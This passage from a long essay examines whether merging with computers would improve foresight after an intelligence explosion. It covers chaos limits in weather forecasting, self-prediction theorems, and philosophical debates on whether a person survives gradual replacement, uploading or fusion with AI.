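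Palmer gave the example of a weather model that can forecast seven days ahead and whose grid spacing is then halved. The model now represents smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarters. Even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to only 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days, and only an error of exactly zero would allow a longer one. In a system like this, enhanced and unenhanced forecasters could both approach the same date, but neither could forecast beyond it.

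Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, behave this way. He related the question to the unsolved problem of whether they always have smooth solutions. Since then, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has presented an AI proof, with a version in Lean, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. But this doesn't settle whether small errors spoil forecasts of ordinary weather by a fixed date.

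The evidence that they do comes mostly from simulations and from the record of real forecasts. Palmer, Andreas Döring and Gregory Seregin reviewed it in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) and concluded that the effect exists but is intermittent, and that forecasters can often tell in advance when it will matter. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke Sr., Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argued that the butterfly itself is a bad example, because molecular friction would damp out the flap of its wings long before it could cause a tornado. They distinguished this from the general sensitivity to starting conditions, which still limits forecasters with imperfect instruments.

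The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 estimate from an early model whose errors doubled every five days, and challenges it using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model's starting conditions until its forecasts came as close as possible to what had happened. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of forecasts that used more precise arithmetic, some skill lasted 33 days.

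GraphCast can forecast the weather a month ahead from certain starting conditions. But Vonich and Hakim found those conditions by using the weather that followed, and finding them in advance, as a superhuman forecaster would have to, remains an open problem. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by only 21 percent at the peak, on day four. Much of the adjustment had apparently corrected GraphCast's mistakes.

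Real forecasts have improved steadily but slowly. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found a gain of about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil says, it grows about 180-fold in a decade. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI forecasts have 5 to 15 percent lower errors than the physics-based ones for most variables, and for precipitation they gain up to one day.

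AI weather models seem to forecast well partly because their training data are incomplete. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. Networks trained on complete data behaved more like the real system, in which small errors grow quickly, so their own small errors grew quickly too. The researchers found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in one-day steps stayed skillful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps stayed skillful for only 2.0.

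A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail and learning only its average effect, so a mind that takes in more detail won't necessarily see further ahead. But ignoring detail may make unprecedented extremes harder to forecast, and anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion would be dealing almost entirely with such extremes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues asked whether the missing detail is part of the reason AI models struggle with them.

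Forecasters can still give probabilities, and *Beyond chaos* (2025) treats this as the proper goal wherever prediction has built-in limits. Weather centers typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, and Palmer described aid agencies that send supplies once the probability of a disaster passes a threshold chosen in advance. The forecast horizon also depends on what is being predicted, which makes it more like Hanson's "fog" than a wall. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

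Nobody has measured *λ* for a civilization, and it may not have a single value. Some small differences between societies probably grow, while others die out, as with Bostrom's marble at the bottom of a bowl. People also correct errors deliberately. A superintelligence with enough control over events could predict many of them by deciding what they will be, though this would work less well if it had rivals.

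### Skill against pace

In an intelligence explosion, unlike in weather, events would speed up as forecasters improved. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from any published model, that enhancement multiplies the amount of change a forecaster can predict by *a* and the pace of change by *b*. The forecaster could then see *a*/*b* times as far ahead in calendar time.

Suppose a forecaster can see ten years ahead. If merging makes her five times better but the world changes twenty times faster, she can see two and a half years ahead. An unenhanced neighbor who started with the same ability can see only six months ahead. Merging has given her an advantage over her neighbor, but both see less far than they did before anyone merged.

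The chaos formula shows how hard it can be to raise *a*. If errors double every two days, a ten-day horizon allows for five doublings. A thousandfold gain in precision adds about ten doublings, raising *a* to 3, and a millionfold gain raises it to 5. If events then speed up a thousandfold, like the work of Kurzweil's imagined scientists, keeping the ten-day horizon requires an *a* of 1,000. That means allowing for 5,000 doublings, which requires about 10^1500 times more precision.

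Many things are far more predictable than this. Astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, and new inventions don't change when eclipses happen. Enhancement could therefore extend the horizon for some questions while the horizon for others collapses. But the proposal is mostly about questions that new technology does affect, and for those *b* is large.

### Forecasters inside the world they forecast

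Even in a world without chaos, forecasters would have trouble predicting themselves. Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a predicting machine couldn't answer every question about its own future, even if the laws of physics were deterministic. It would need an up-to-date description of itself, but recording the description changes the machine, so the description is out of date as soon as it is complete.

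Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist knows everything about your brain and correctly predicts what you will choose, but doesn't tell you. If you had read and believed the prediction, your brain would no longer have been in the state the scientist based it on. The scientist might be able to allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if you believed it. But you wouldn't have to accept that one either, because it might well be false if you didn't believe it.

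David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved theorems about this kind of limit. He described a forecasting device by its setup and by the yes-or-no answer it eventually gives. A device can infer something, in his sense, if for every yes-or-no question about its value there is a setup that guarantees the right answer. No device can infer its own answer, for the following reason:

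1. One question about the device's answer is "Will this device answer no?"
2. If the device can infer its own answer, some setup guarantees a correct reply to that question.
3. If the device replies yes, then it has not answered no, so the reply is wrong.
4. If the device replies no, then it has answered no. The correct reply was yes, so it is wrong again.
5. No setup can therefore guarantee a correct reply.

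In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert traced proofs of this sort to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who supposedly said that all Cretans are liars. The argument doesn't depend on speed, memory, chaos or quantum mechanics, so a faster device with more memory would face the same limit. Wolpert pointed out that the limit holds even if somebody gives the device the right answer in advance.

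He also applied it to Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that someone who knew the present state of a deterministic universe completely could predict its whole future. Suppose a computer displays its prediction at noon. Let *H* be the set of midnight states that the laws of physics would produce from all the possible noon states in which the display reads "yes". If the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside *H* at midnight, either answer will be wrong. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside *H*. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside *H*, because in classical physics two different states never turn into the same one.

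The same argument works with two forecasters, provided that the setup of one doesn't limit the setup of the other. Suppose Alice and Bob each claim to predict the other infallibly. Alice must answer whether Bob will say yes, and Bob must answer whether Alice will say no. Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

A superintelligence might still be able to predict an unenhanced human perfectly, but two superintelligences that were independent in this sense couldn't both predict each other perfectly. Merger would make some people better at predicting everyone else, but it would also create more minds that are hard to predict. If everyone merged, it isn't clear that society would be more predictable for anyone.

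These theorems rule out only guarantees, and the questions that defeat the device are contrived. Wolpert said that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions. For any one quantity, some possible device can infer it. A merged human could be right about nearly everything of practical interest without contradicting these theorems.

Wolpert also complained that some earlier work on self-prediction was informal, and that it wrongly claimed a forecast can't account for how its subject will react to learning it. Engineers design control systems that account for such reactions, and the economist Herbert Simon had shown in 1954 that pollsters sometimes can too. Suppose voters like an underdog, so that a candidate whose published forecast is a share *p* of the vote actually gets 0.6 − 0.2*p*. A pollster who publishes 50 percent will be right, because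 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This works because the voters' response is gradual, and it doesn't work on someone who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

Popper argued from his conclusion about self-prediction that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history either. He meant this to cover any scientific predictor, whether a human, a calculating machine or even a society of predictors, so it would also cover a human joined to a machine.

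People can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. In 2025, a mathematician could have bet that someone would settle the Navier–Stokes problem within five years, and even bet on the answer, without knowing how the proof would go. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a Stone Age prophet who predicts the wheel and, when asked what a wheel is, has to invent it in order to answer. The prophet could instead have predicted a device for moving heavy loads more easily, which for many purposes, such as deciding whether to breed more oxen, would have been the useful part of the prediction.

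Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under particular conditions. His argument also applies only to predictors' own future discoveries. Merged humans might know what unenhanced scientists would eventually find, just as teachers often know what their students will work out by the end of the week. But they would have no such lead over their own future discoveries or those of machines at their level, which are the discoveries that would drive events after a singularity.

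### Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

A forecaster who can't predict what a more intelligent agent will do may still be able to predict the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew that it would try to win and could be fairly confident that it would beat them.

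You can consistently be sure of a game's result and unsure of every move that leads to it. To show this, the entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a merit you missed, whereas the same kind of move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

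You know Deep Blue chooses its moves because they help it win, but a list of probabilities for single moves doesn't capture this. The list could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each one a 5 percent chance, Deep Blue will play exactly one in 20 of them, as you predicted.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gave a short proof of the claim about moves. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy accepted that people might still predict some decisions better than chance.

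The proof assumes that the person predicts by thinking. Someone with a copy of the superintelligence and a faster computer could run the copy and read off its decisions in advance, without becoming smarter in the ordinary sense. A merged human might be well placed to do this with existing machines, but it would be harder with the next generation, which would presumably run on the fastest computers available. A person about to upgrade would have a similar problem. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea to agents that build their own successors or modify their own code. Such agents have to judge whether a design is good without knowing exactly what it will do.

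Everyone knows the goal of chess, so predicting the winner is easy when one player is much stronger. If Deep Blue played an equally strong program, spectators couldn't predict the moves or the winner. Bostrom's predictions about the distant future have the same weakness, because several agents of similar strength might have different goals.

Very simple domains are an exception, because superhuman play may be impossible in them. Hutter's example was tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn and no intelligence can improve on it. An unenhanced person can predict that two superintelligences playing tic-tac-toe will draw.

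### Expecting to know later

Someone who plans to merge with a computer in ten years can't benefit now from what they will know then. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from *Belief and the Will* (1984), explains why. Under the principle, if you learned that you would later give a claim a probability of *r*, you should give it a probability of *r* now. Your present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each one.

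Suppose you think there is a 0.4 chance that a certain treaty will last until 2060. You expect that after merging you will know much more and will put the chance at either 0.9 or 0.1. For your beliefs to be consistent, you must think there is a 0.375 chance that you will arrive at 0.9 and a 0.625 chance of 0.1. The average of your possible future estimates, weighted by these chances, is 0.3375 + 0.0625, which is still 0.4. If you expected the average to be higher, you would already have a reason to raise your estimate.

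Your later forecast would be much better. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. If your probabilities are accurate, your expected score on the treaty would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. You can't have any of that improvement in advance, but once you have it, an unenhanced friend who trusts you can adopt your new probability and forecast the treaty as well as you do.

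Expecting to know more later can still affect what you should do now. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, proved in 1967 that an ideally rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. That is a reason to put off irreversible choices until after a merger if waiting does no harm, but in a fast takeoff it might do a great deal of harm.

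The reflection principle also has exceptions. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Even if you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't start believing now that you can fly. A merger might change people's beliefs by giving them better evidence and judgment, or it might act more like the drug, for example if an implant instilled its manufacturer's opinions. In that case, knowing which opinions they would end up with would give people no reason to adopt them early.

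## Thought experiments on whether the person survives the merger

Van Fraassen's principle is about a person's own later opinions, so anyone who applies it to a merger assumes that the merged being will be the same person. Asking the merged being wouldn't test this assumption, because a good enough copy of Kurzweil would claim to be Kurzweil whether or not it was. Philosophers use imagined cases instead, mostly about uploading (moving a mind from a brain to a computer).

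In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers describes a man called Dave, whose surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months. Each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did, so Dave behaves as he would have without the surgery. A merger also involves growth, so suppose that after the last operation Dave's capacity doubles every sixteen months, the doubling time Kurzweil gives for computing power per dollar. Twenty doublings take almost 27 years and multiply his capacity by about a million. Is the mind that exists 35 years after the first operation still Dave?

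### What Dave would have to keep

Many philosophers would look for psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Today's Dave remembers some of what yesterday's Dave did and carries out some of his plans, and yesterday's Dave was linked to the Dave of the day before in the same way. The operations don't break this chain, and neither does gradual growth. On this view, the later Dave is still Dave, even if he has forgotten everything that happened before the surgery.

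Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the starting point for most later work, distinguished connectedness, the direct links between a person at one time and at another, from continuity, the chain those links form over time. Connectedness comes in degrees and can weaken while the chain stays unbroken. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of a person's memories, aims and traits carry over from each year to the next. About half are left after 13 or 14 years, and 0.6 percent after a century. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human gets through a century of thought in about five weeks. Machine memory might not fade like this, but perfect recall wouldn't by itself preserve a person's aims or character.

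Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a different body, so that two people wake up with the patient's memories and character. If only one half had survived, most people would say the patient had survived, and it would be odd if the other half's survival turned this into a death. But the patient can't be both people, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say the patient is one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the patient keeps everything worth wanting from survival without being identical to anyone afterwards. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) takes up his argument and describes the same lesson for a replica, that its psychological ties to the original matter more than whether it is strictly the same individual.

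Another of Parfit's cases is closer to merger. Surgeons replace some of his cells with cells modeled on Greta Garbo's, and the more they replace, the more the result resembles Garbo at thirty. The results range from Parfit himself to someone with no connection to him, and he could find no point in between where he would cease to exist. He thought it an empty question whether a patient in the middle would "really" be him, because anyone who knew which cells had been replaced and what the patient was like would already know everything about the case. Dave's growth puts him somewhere on a similar range.

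In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson defends a very different theory, that you are an animal. He argues that there is an animal thinking in your chair, and that if you were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair. An animal survives as long as processes such as breathing and metabolism continue, whether or not it keeps its memories. Most people feel that if a surgeon moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another head, you would go with it. Olson has to accept that you would stay behind, much as if you had donated a kidney.

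Silicon isn't alive, so each operation makes the animal Dave slightly smaller. If the surgeons spare the brainstem, which keeps the body breathing, the animal could survive all the operations and the growth that follows. But by then a machine in its skull is doing the thinking, which badly weakens Olson's reason for identifying Dave with the animal. Dave dies if the surgeons move the thinking to a data center and let the body die.

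In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 34 percent accepted or leaned toward a psychological theory of personal identity, 17 percent a biological one, and 12 percent the view that identity is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveler and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38 percent said the traveler would survive and 31 percent said the traveler would die. Support for survival was lower when David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about uploading in 2020, with about 27 percent saying the person would survive and 54 percent saying the person would die.

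### Patterns and copies

People who think of minds as software tend to hold the pattern view, that a person is the organization of a brain and not its material. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, defended this view with the best-known story of neuron replacement. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models it, and runs the program on a computer beside the table. The surgeon fits tiny relays around the clump and gives the patient a button that switches from the neurons to the program. The patient presses and releases the button until satisfied that switching makes no difference. The surgeon then removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient is in the computer, with no interruption in thought.

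Moravec proposed another method that looks more like merger. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain, and connect the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes signals across and learns from them. Later it adds messages of its own, and it takes over lost functions as the brain ages and fails. Moravec considered such methods real and desirable possibilities, because he expected machines to overtake people who didn't keep up with "the technologies of thought".

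He compared a person to a written message, which is still one message no matter how many books it appears in. If a machine makes two of you and someone immediately destroys one, nobody has died. But the two copies start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences, so destroying one after a year is murder.

Goldwater (2021) argued in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of personal identity instead assume that a mind is a particular thing. Moravec seems to have been willing to accept that a mind is abstract. But a forecaster has to learn, and an abstract object such as a text can't. Once two copies of a person have read different news, they are two people by Moravec's own rule, so whatever they still share isn't what makes the forecasts.

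Kurzweil holds the pattern view too, but he has given one of the best arguments against it. Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists while the water changes. He then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Someone could copy him while he slept. He would still be there in the morning, so the copy would not be him.
2. If the copier then destroyed the original, that would be the end of him, even if nobody could tell.
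3. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it would be the end of him as well.
4. But his body replaces its own matter all the time. Is he constantly being succeeded by someone who only resembles him?

He overstated the turnover, since neurons in the cortex keep much of their DNA for life, but the puzzle requires only substantial replacement, and he left the puzzle unresolved. The weak step is the third, which treats two processes as equivalent because they end in the same state. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a genuine one, but it is still a forgery because of how it was made. Someone who thinks a person's history matters in the same way can accept gradual replacement but refuse the copier.

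The pattern view also fits enhancement badly, since enhancement is meant to change the pattern. Kurzweil allowed for change that is slow and continuous with the past self, but gaining thousands of times more capacity in the 2030s may not count as slow.

### Whether a silicon Dave would feel anything

If the new circuits left Dave with no experience at all, it would hardly matter to him whether the result was still Dave. The simplest argument that experience would continue is a weak induction, which *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents in order to dispute. On this argument, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing them all one at a time makes no difference either. The same reasoning would show that removing grains of sand one at a time never gets rid of a heap.

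Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gave a better argument that doesn't depend on small changes being harmless. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument runs:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly the same functional organization as Dave's brain, has no experience.
2. Imagine a series of systems between Dave and Robot, each with one more neuron swapped for a chip that does the same job. All of them process information and behave as Dave does.
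3. Dave's experience is vivid and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
4. If it vanishes at one step, then swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, blots out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has jumps like that.
5. If it fades, there is somebody in the middle, called Joe. At a basketball game Joe experiences a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. Joe still describes the red as bright, and judges it to be bright. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.
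6. Neither possibility is believable, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

John Searle suggested that a patient in Joe's position might know the truth but be unable to report it. The patient would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replied that the patient could not form this horrified new belief, because his brain is doing exactly what Dave's brain does when Dave is enjoying the game.

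Ned Block has objected that something is plainly wrong with Joe, because his introspection is misfiring. Calling him healthy because he functions like Dave assumes that function is what counts. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) mentions this objection but relies on a different one. It supposes that a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity in the way that water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing producing it is a brain. For systems in the middle, there is then no definite answer to whether they have Dave's vivid experience, but they definitely don't have a different one, such as a faded version of it. There is also no single neuron whose replacement ends the experience.

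Mogensen's reply works if you accept its assumptions, which he admits are controversial. One is that there can be no fact of the matter about whether a being is conscious at all, which many people will find as hard to believe as the case of Joe. He also tries to show only that Chalmers hasn't proved that Robot has experience, not that Robot lacks it.

An actual operation wouldn't do much to settle whether the person survives. Chalmers considered a switch much like Moravec's button, which moves part of a person's processing between neurons and silicon. He pointed out that everybody already knows the person will report no change. A respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies for later revival, noted that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for brain emulation would remain enthusiastic "by definition".

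The larger problem for merger is that the argument covers only chips that match the neurons they replace. It applies to Dave's 100 months of surgery but not to the next 27 years, when the added hardware does things no part of his brain ever did. Chalmers's reasoning doesn't rule out that Dave's original capacity is fully conscious and the rest isn't.

### Gradual and sudden uploading

Chalmers thinks that even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how he could become Dave just because someone destroyed BioDave. So it seems that Dave would die in destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain.

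The monthly operations suggest the reverse. Dave after one month is surely Dave, and replacing another 1 percent shouldn't change that, so Dave after 100 months is Dave. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in hours, minutes or seconds. If he survives all of these, he would seem to survive an instant replacement too, which is the same as destructive uploading.

The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is to treat BioDave and DigiDave like the two halves of Parfit's divided patient. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains in a gradual upload pass identity on, as a ship stays the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but not if a yard builds a duplicate. Chalmers leans toward optimism and is "reasonably confident" that people would survive a gradual upload, but he would hesitate before a destructive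 one.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that a person would survive uploading, even if it were gradual. They argued that a person can't be in Australia at one moment and in an American computer the next without passing through the places between, and they thought a gradual upload would involve a similar jump when the computer assembles its data. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers said that gradual uploading involves no such jump, because a working mind is present throughout and moves one neuron at a time. He also questioned whether jumps are impossible, suggesting that Yale University could have moved to New Haven by decree without passing through the places between.

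Yale isn't a convincing example, because the people who run a university partly decide what counts as the same university. Chalmers himself had remarked that questions about ships may be merely verbal, while the question of personal survival "runs deeper than that". His point about gradual uploading is much stronger, and later work supports distinguishing gradual uploading from scanning. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the first but not the second, arguing that they differ in immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states.

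Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019), which Nautilus excerpted, argues against the pattern view itself. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to scan his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he gets out of the scanner with the tumor, and the android takes over his name and possessions. Both have his pattern, so Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person. A defender of the pattern view could add that the person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, but then nobody could survive by being scanned into a machine.

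Some writers accept that both men are Sullivan. An article from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, defends branching identity, the view that one stream of consciousness can divide into two that both continue the original. The man in the scanner is horrified because he expected to be the one who woke up cured. On this view, someone with an equally good claim to be Sullivan did wake up cured, which is coherent but would be little comfort to the man still in the scanner.

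Merger of Kurzweil's kind mostly avoids this objection, because the brain stays where it is, but Schneider's other warning still applies. She writes that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves could end their lives without knowing it. Chalmers thinks a person survives an overhaul of their whole mental architecture if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Children become adults in this way, so if great change alone were fatal, nobody would survive growing up. But as the arithmetic of connectedness shows, the final person can have almost nothing in common with the first, even with continuity at every stage.

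In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) raises doubts about any move to new hardware. Wang argues that consciousness depends on the particular conditions of the body that realizes it, so copying its structure can't carry it over. Uploading is then pointless if the upload isn't conscious, and if it is, Wang argues, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second point is convincing about a scan, but it needs more argument for Dave, whose body never contains separate candidates for "it" and "me".

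### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people can decide against uploading without settling whether they would survive it. Searle may be right that computers can't think, in which case uploading is suicide. Agar called this argument Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager about belief in God. He restated it in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), arguing that uploading is irrational for anyone who cares about their own survival because the risk that it will fail can't be eliminated.

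Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, objected that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide anyone, because too many actions fall under it. He also thought the risk was lower than Agar recognized. *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) identifies the crucial premise as the claim that uploading has a lower expected payoff than staying as you are. Let *S* be the value of staying, *U* the value of a successful upload, and *p* the chance that uploading kills you, with death counted as zero. Uploading has the higher expected payoff if (1 − *p*)*U* > *S*, or equivalently if *p* < 1 − *S*/*U*.

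If a successful upload is only 10 percent better than staying, refusing is the better choice at any risk above about 9 percent. If it is ten times better, accepting is the better choice at any risk below 90 percent. Agar's wager is therefore strong if medicine gives people who decline long and healthy lives, and weak if declining leaves them helpless among much faster minds. It also applies less to a merger that adds hardware and keeps the brain working, since a person who felt something going wrong could stop. But if Chalmers is right about what patients will report, they might not feel anything wrong.

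### Minds that grow, fuse and split

Vinge's dilemma is that a long-lived mind either becomes a "tape loop" or outgrows its old self. Bernard Williams posed a similar dilemma in 1973 about an opera heroine who has been 42 years old for three centuries. If her character stays fixed, she runs out of things worth doing, but if it changes enough, she has little reason to look forward to the life of whoever she becomes.

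Vinge wrote that the grown mind "would be everything the original was, but vastly more". Dave could keep every memory from before the surgery, and those memories might still make up only a millionth of what he knows. Counting surviving connections, as Parfit did, would then show no loss. But memories that make up so little of a mind may have little influence on what it wants, and that influence is much of what people hope to keep by surviving. So the count isn't a good measure for a mind that grows this much.

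People could also fuse. Moravec expected merged minds to exchange memories and skills, since someone else would usually have better ones. He thought that in the long run you would mostly remember other people's lives while your own memories circulated among the population, and that "larger, communal egos" would replace the individual. Parfit discussed fusion in 1971. He thought two people's compatible traits would survive together in the fused person, while incompatible ones would weaken or cancel each other, and that it would be a mistake to regard this as simply death. But the fused person can't be identical to both original people, for the same reason that a divided patient can't be identical to both halves.

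A merger with an AI that already has memories and aims would be a very unequal fusion. On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later person is you only if nobody else at that time continues you more closely and you are also that person's closest predecessor. If Dave joined an AI with a million times his capacity, the merged mind's closest predecessor would probably be the AI, not Dave. Dave would be more likely to survive if he gradually filled blank hardware himself, though this would give him less of a head start.

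Vinge wondered whether the bandwidth of the connection between self and others could be used to tell them apart. Information moves much faster within a brain than between people, who have to talk, so there is no doubt where one person ends. By that criterion, a fast enough link between people would remove the boundary. This is a stricter standard for merger than the extended mind thesis, under which even a notebook can be part of someone's mind.

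Surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which has about 200 million fibers, compared with about a million in an optic nerve. By the bandwidth criterion, this should have turned one person into two. Moravec reported that the patients seemed almost unaffected, but that in careful tests, some who had read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand and not with the left. That looks like partial division, and it suggests that the boundary of a self can be a matter of degree. It also suggests that a link as fast as an optic nerve might fall far short of making a computer part of anyone.

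If the machine part of Kurzweil's merged person keeps growing and the brain doesn't, the machine part's internal links will eventually carry far more data than its link to the brain. By the bandwidth criterion, the machine part would then be the self, and the brain would be something outside it, connected by a slow link.

Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, tried to make such a future less frightening by comparing it with bacteria and corporations. Bacteria trade genes even across very different types, so the losers of a competition still contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete mostly over knowledge, which usually outlasts the firm that loses, and they can grow, merge and break up. Vinge imagined a network of billions of minds that combine to solve a hard problem and then divide into "smaller souls", some perhaps of human size. He admitted that this undermines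 the idea of a persistent self. When one company absorbs another, the absorbed company's knowledge may well survive, but anyone who wanted that company to continue has still lost it.

### Minds that nobody can copy

Most of these puzzles need a copying machine, and physics might not allow one. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asked whether the no-cloning theorem, the ban on copying unknown quantum states that Nielsen cited, limits how well anyone could scan, copy or predict a human brain. If what a person does depends on tiny quantum details, a scanner would disturb those details by reading them, and DigiDave could only be an approximation. Aaronson called this an unsolved scientific question, since known physics and biology are consistent with either answer, and he is skeptical of the wider picture of freedom he built on it. He also asked how anyone would establish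 that a microchip was functionally equivalent to a neuron, which Moravec assumes in his surgeon example and Chalmers assumes in his argument.

The no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state, but it allows the state to be moved. Physicists can already transfer a particle's quantum state to another place by a process that destroys the original state. If identity depended on such states, a person could in principle be moved without being duplicated. They couldn't move into an ordinary digital computer, however, because the data it stores can be copied.

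There is a good objection to making identity depend on these details. A brain's exact quantum state changes constantly without the person dying, so losing it in a scan shouldn't be fatal either. In the 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that an upload needs to match the brain only to within background noise and ordinary fluctuations. A narrower form of Aaronson's concern remains, which is that an approximate copy might not make the same choices as the original.

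*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) goes further and bases identity partly on quantum properties of the brain, to avoid Parfit's objections from division and teleportation. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that the warm, wet brain destroys quantum states in neurons within about a ten-trillionth of a second, which is a challenge for any theory that needs those states to last. Aaronson's suggestion is less vulnerable to this challenge because it requires only that small quantum events sometimes have large effects on behavior.

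If Aaronson's doubts about copying brains are justified, merger also has a drawback in a world of competing forecasters. An unenhanced brain would be hard for others to predict, but rivals who had a copy of a mind on digital hardware could run it ahead of time to predict what that mind would do.

### Who would be making the forecasts

An unenhanced person could use a forecast without being the forecaster, by asking a merged person or an AI. Surviving the merger matters instead for whether the people who merge gain the foresight themselves and whether the forecaster still wants what they wanted.

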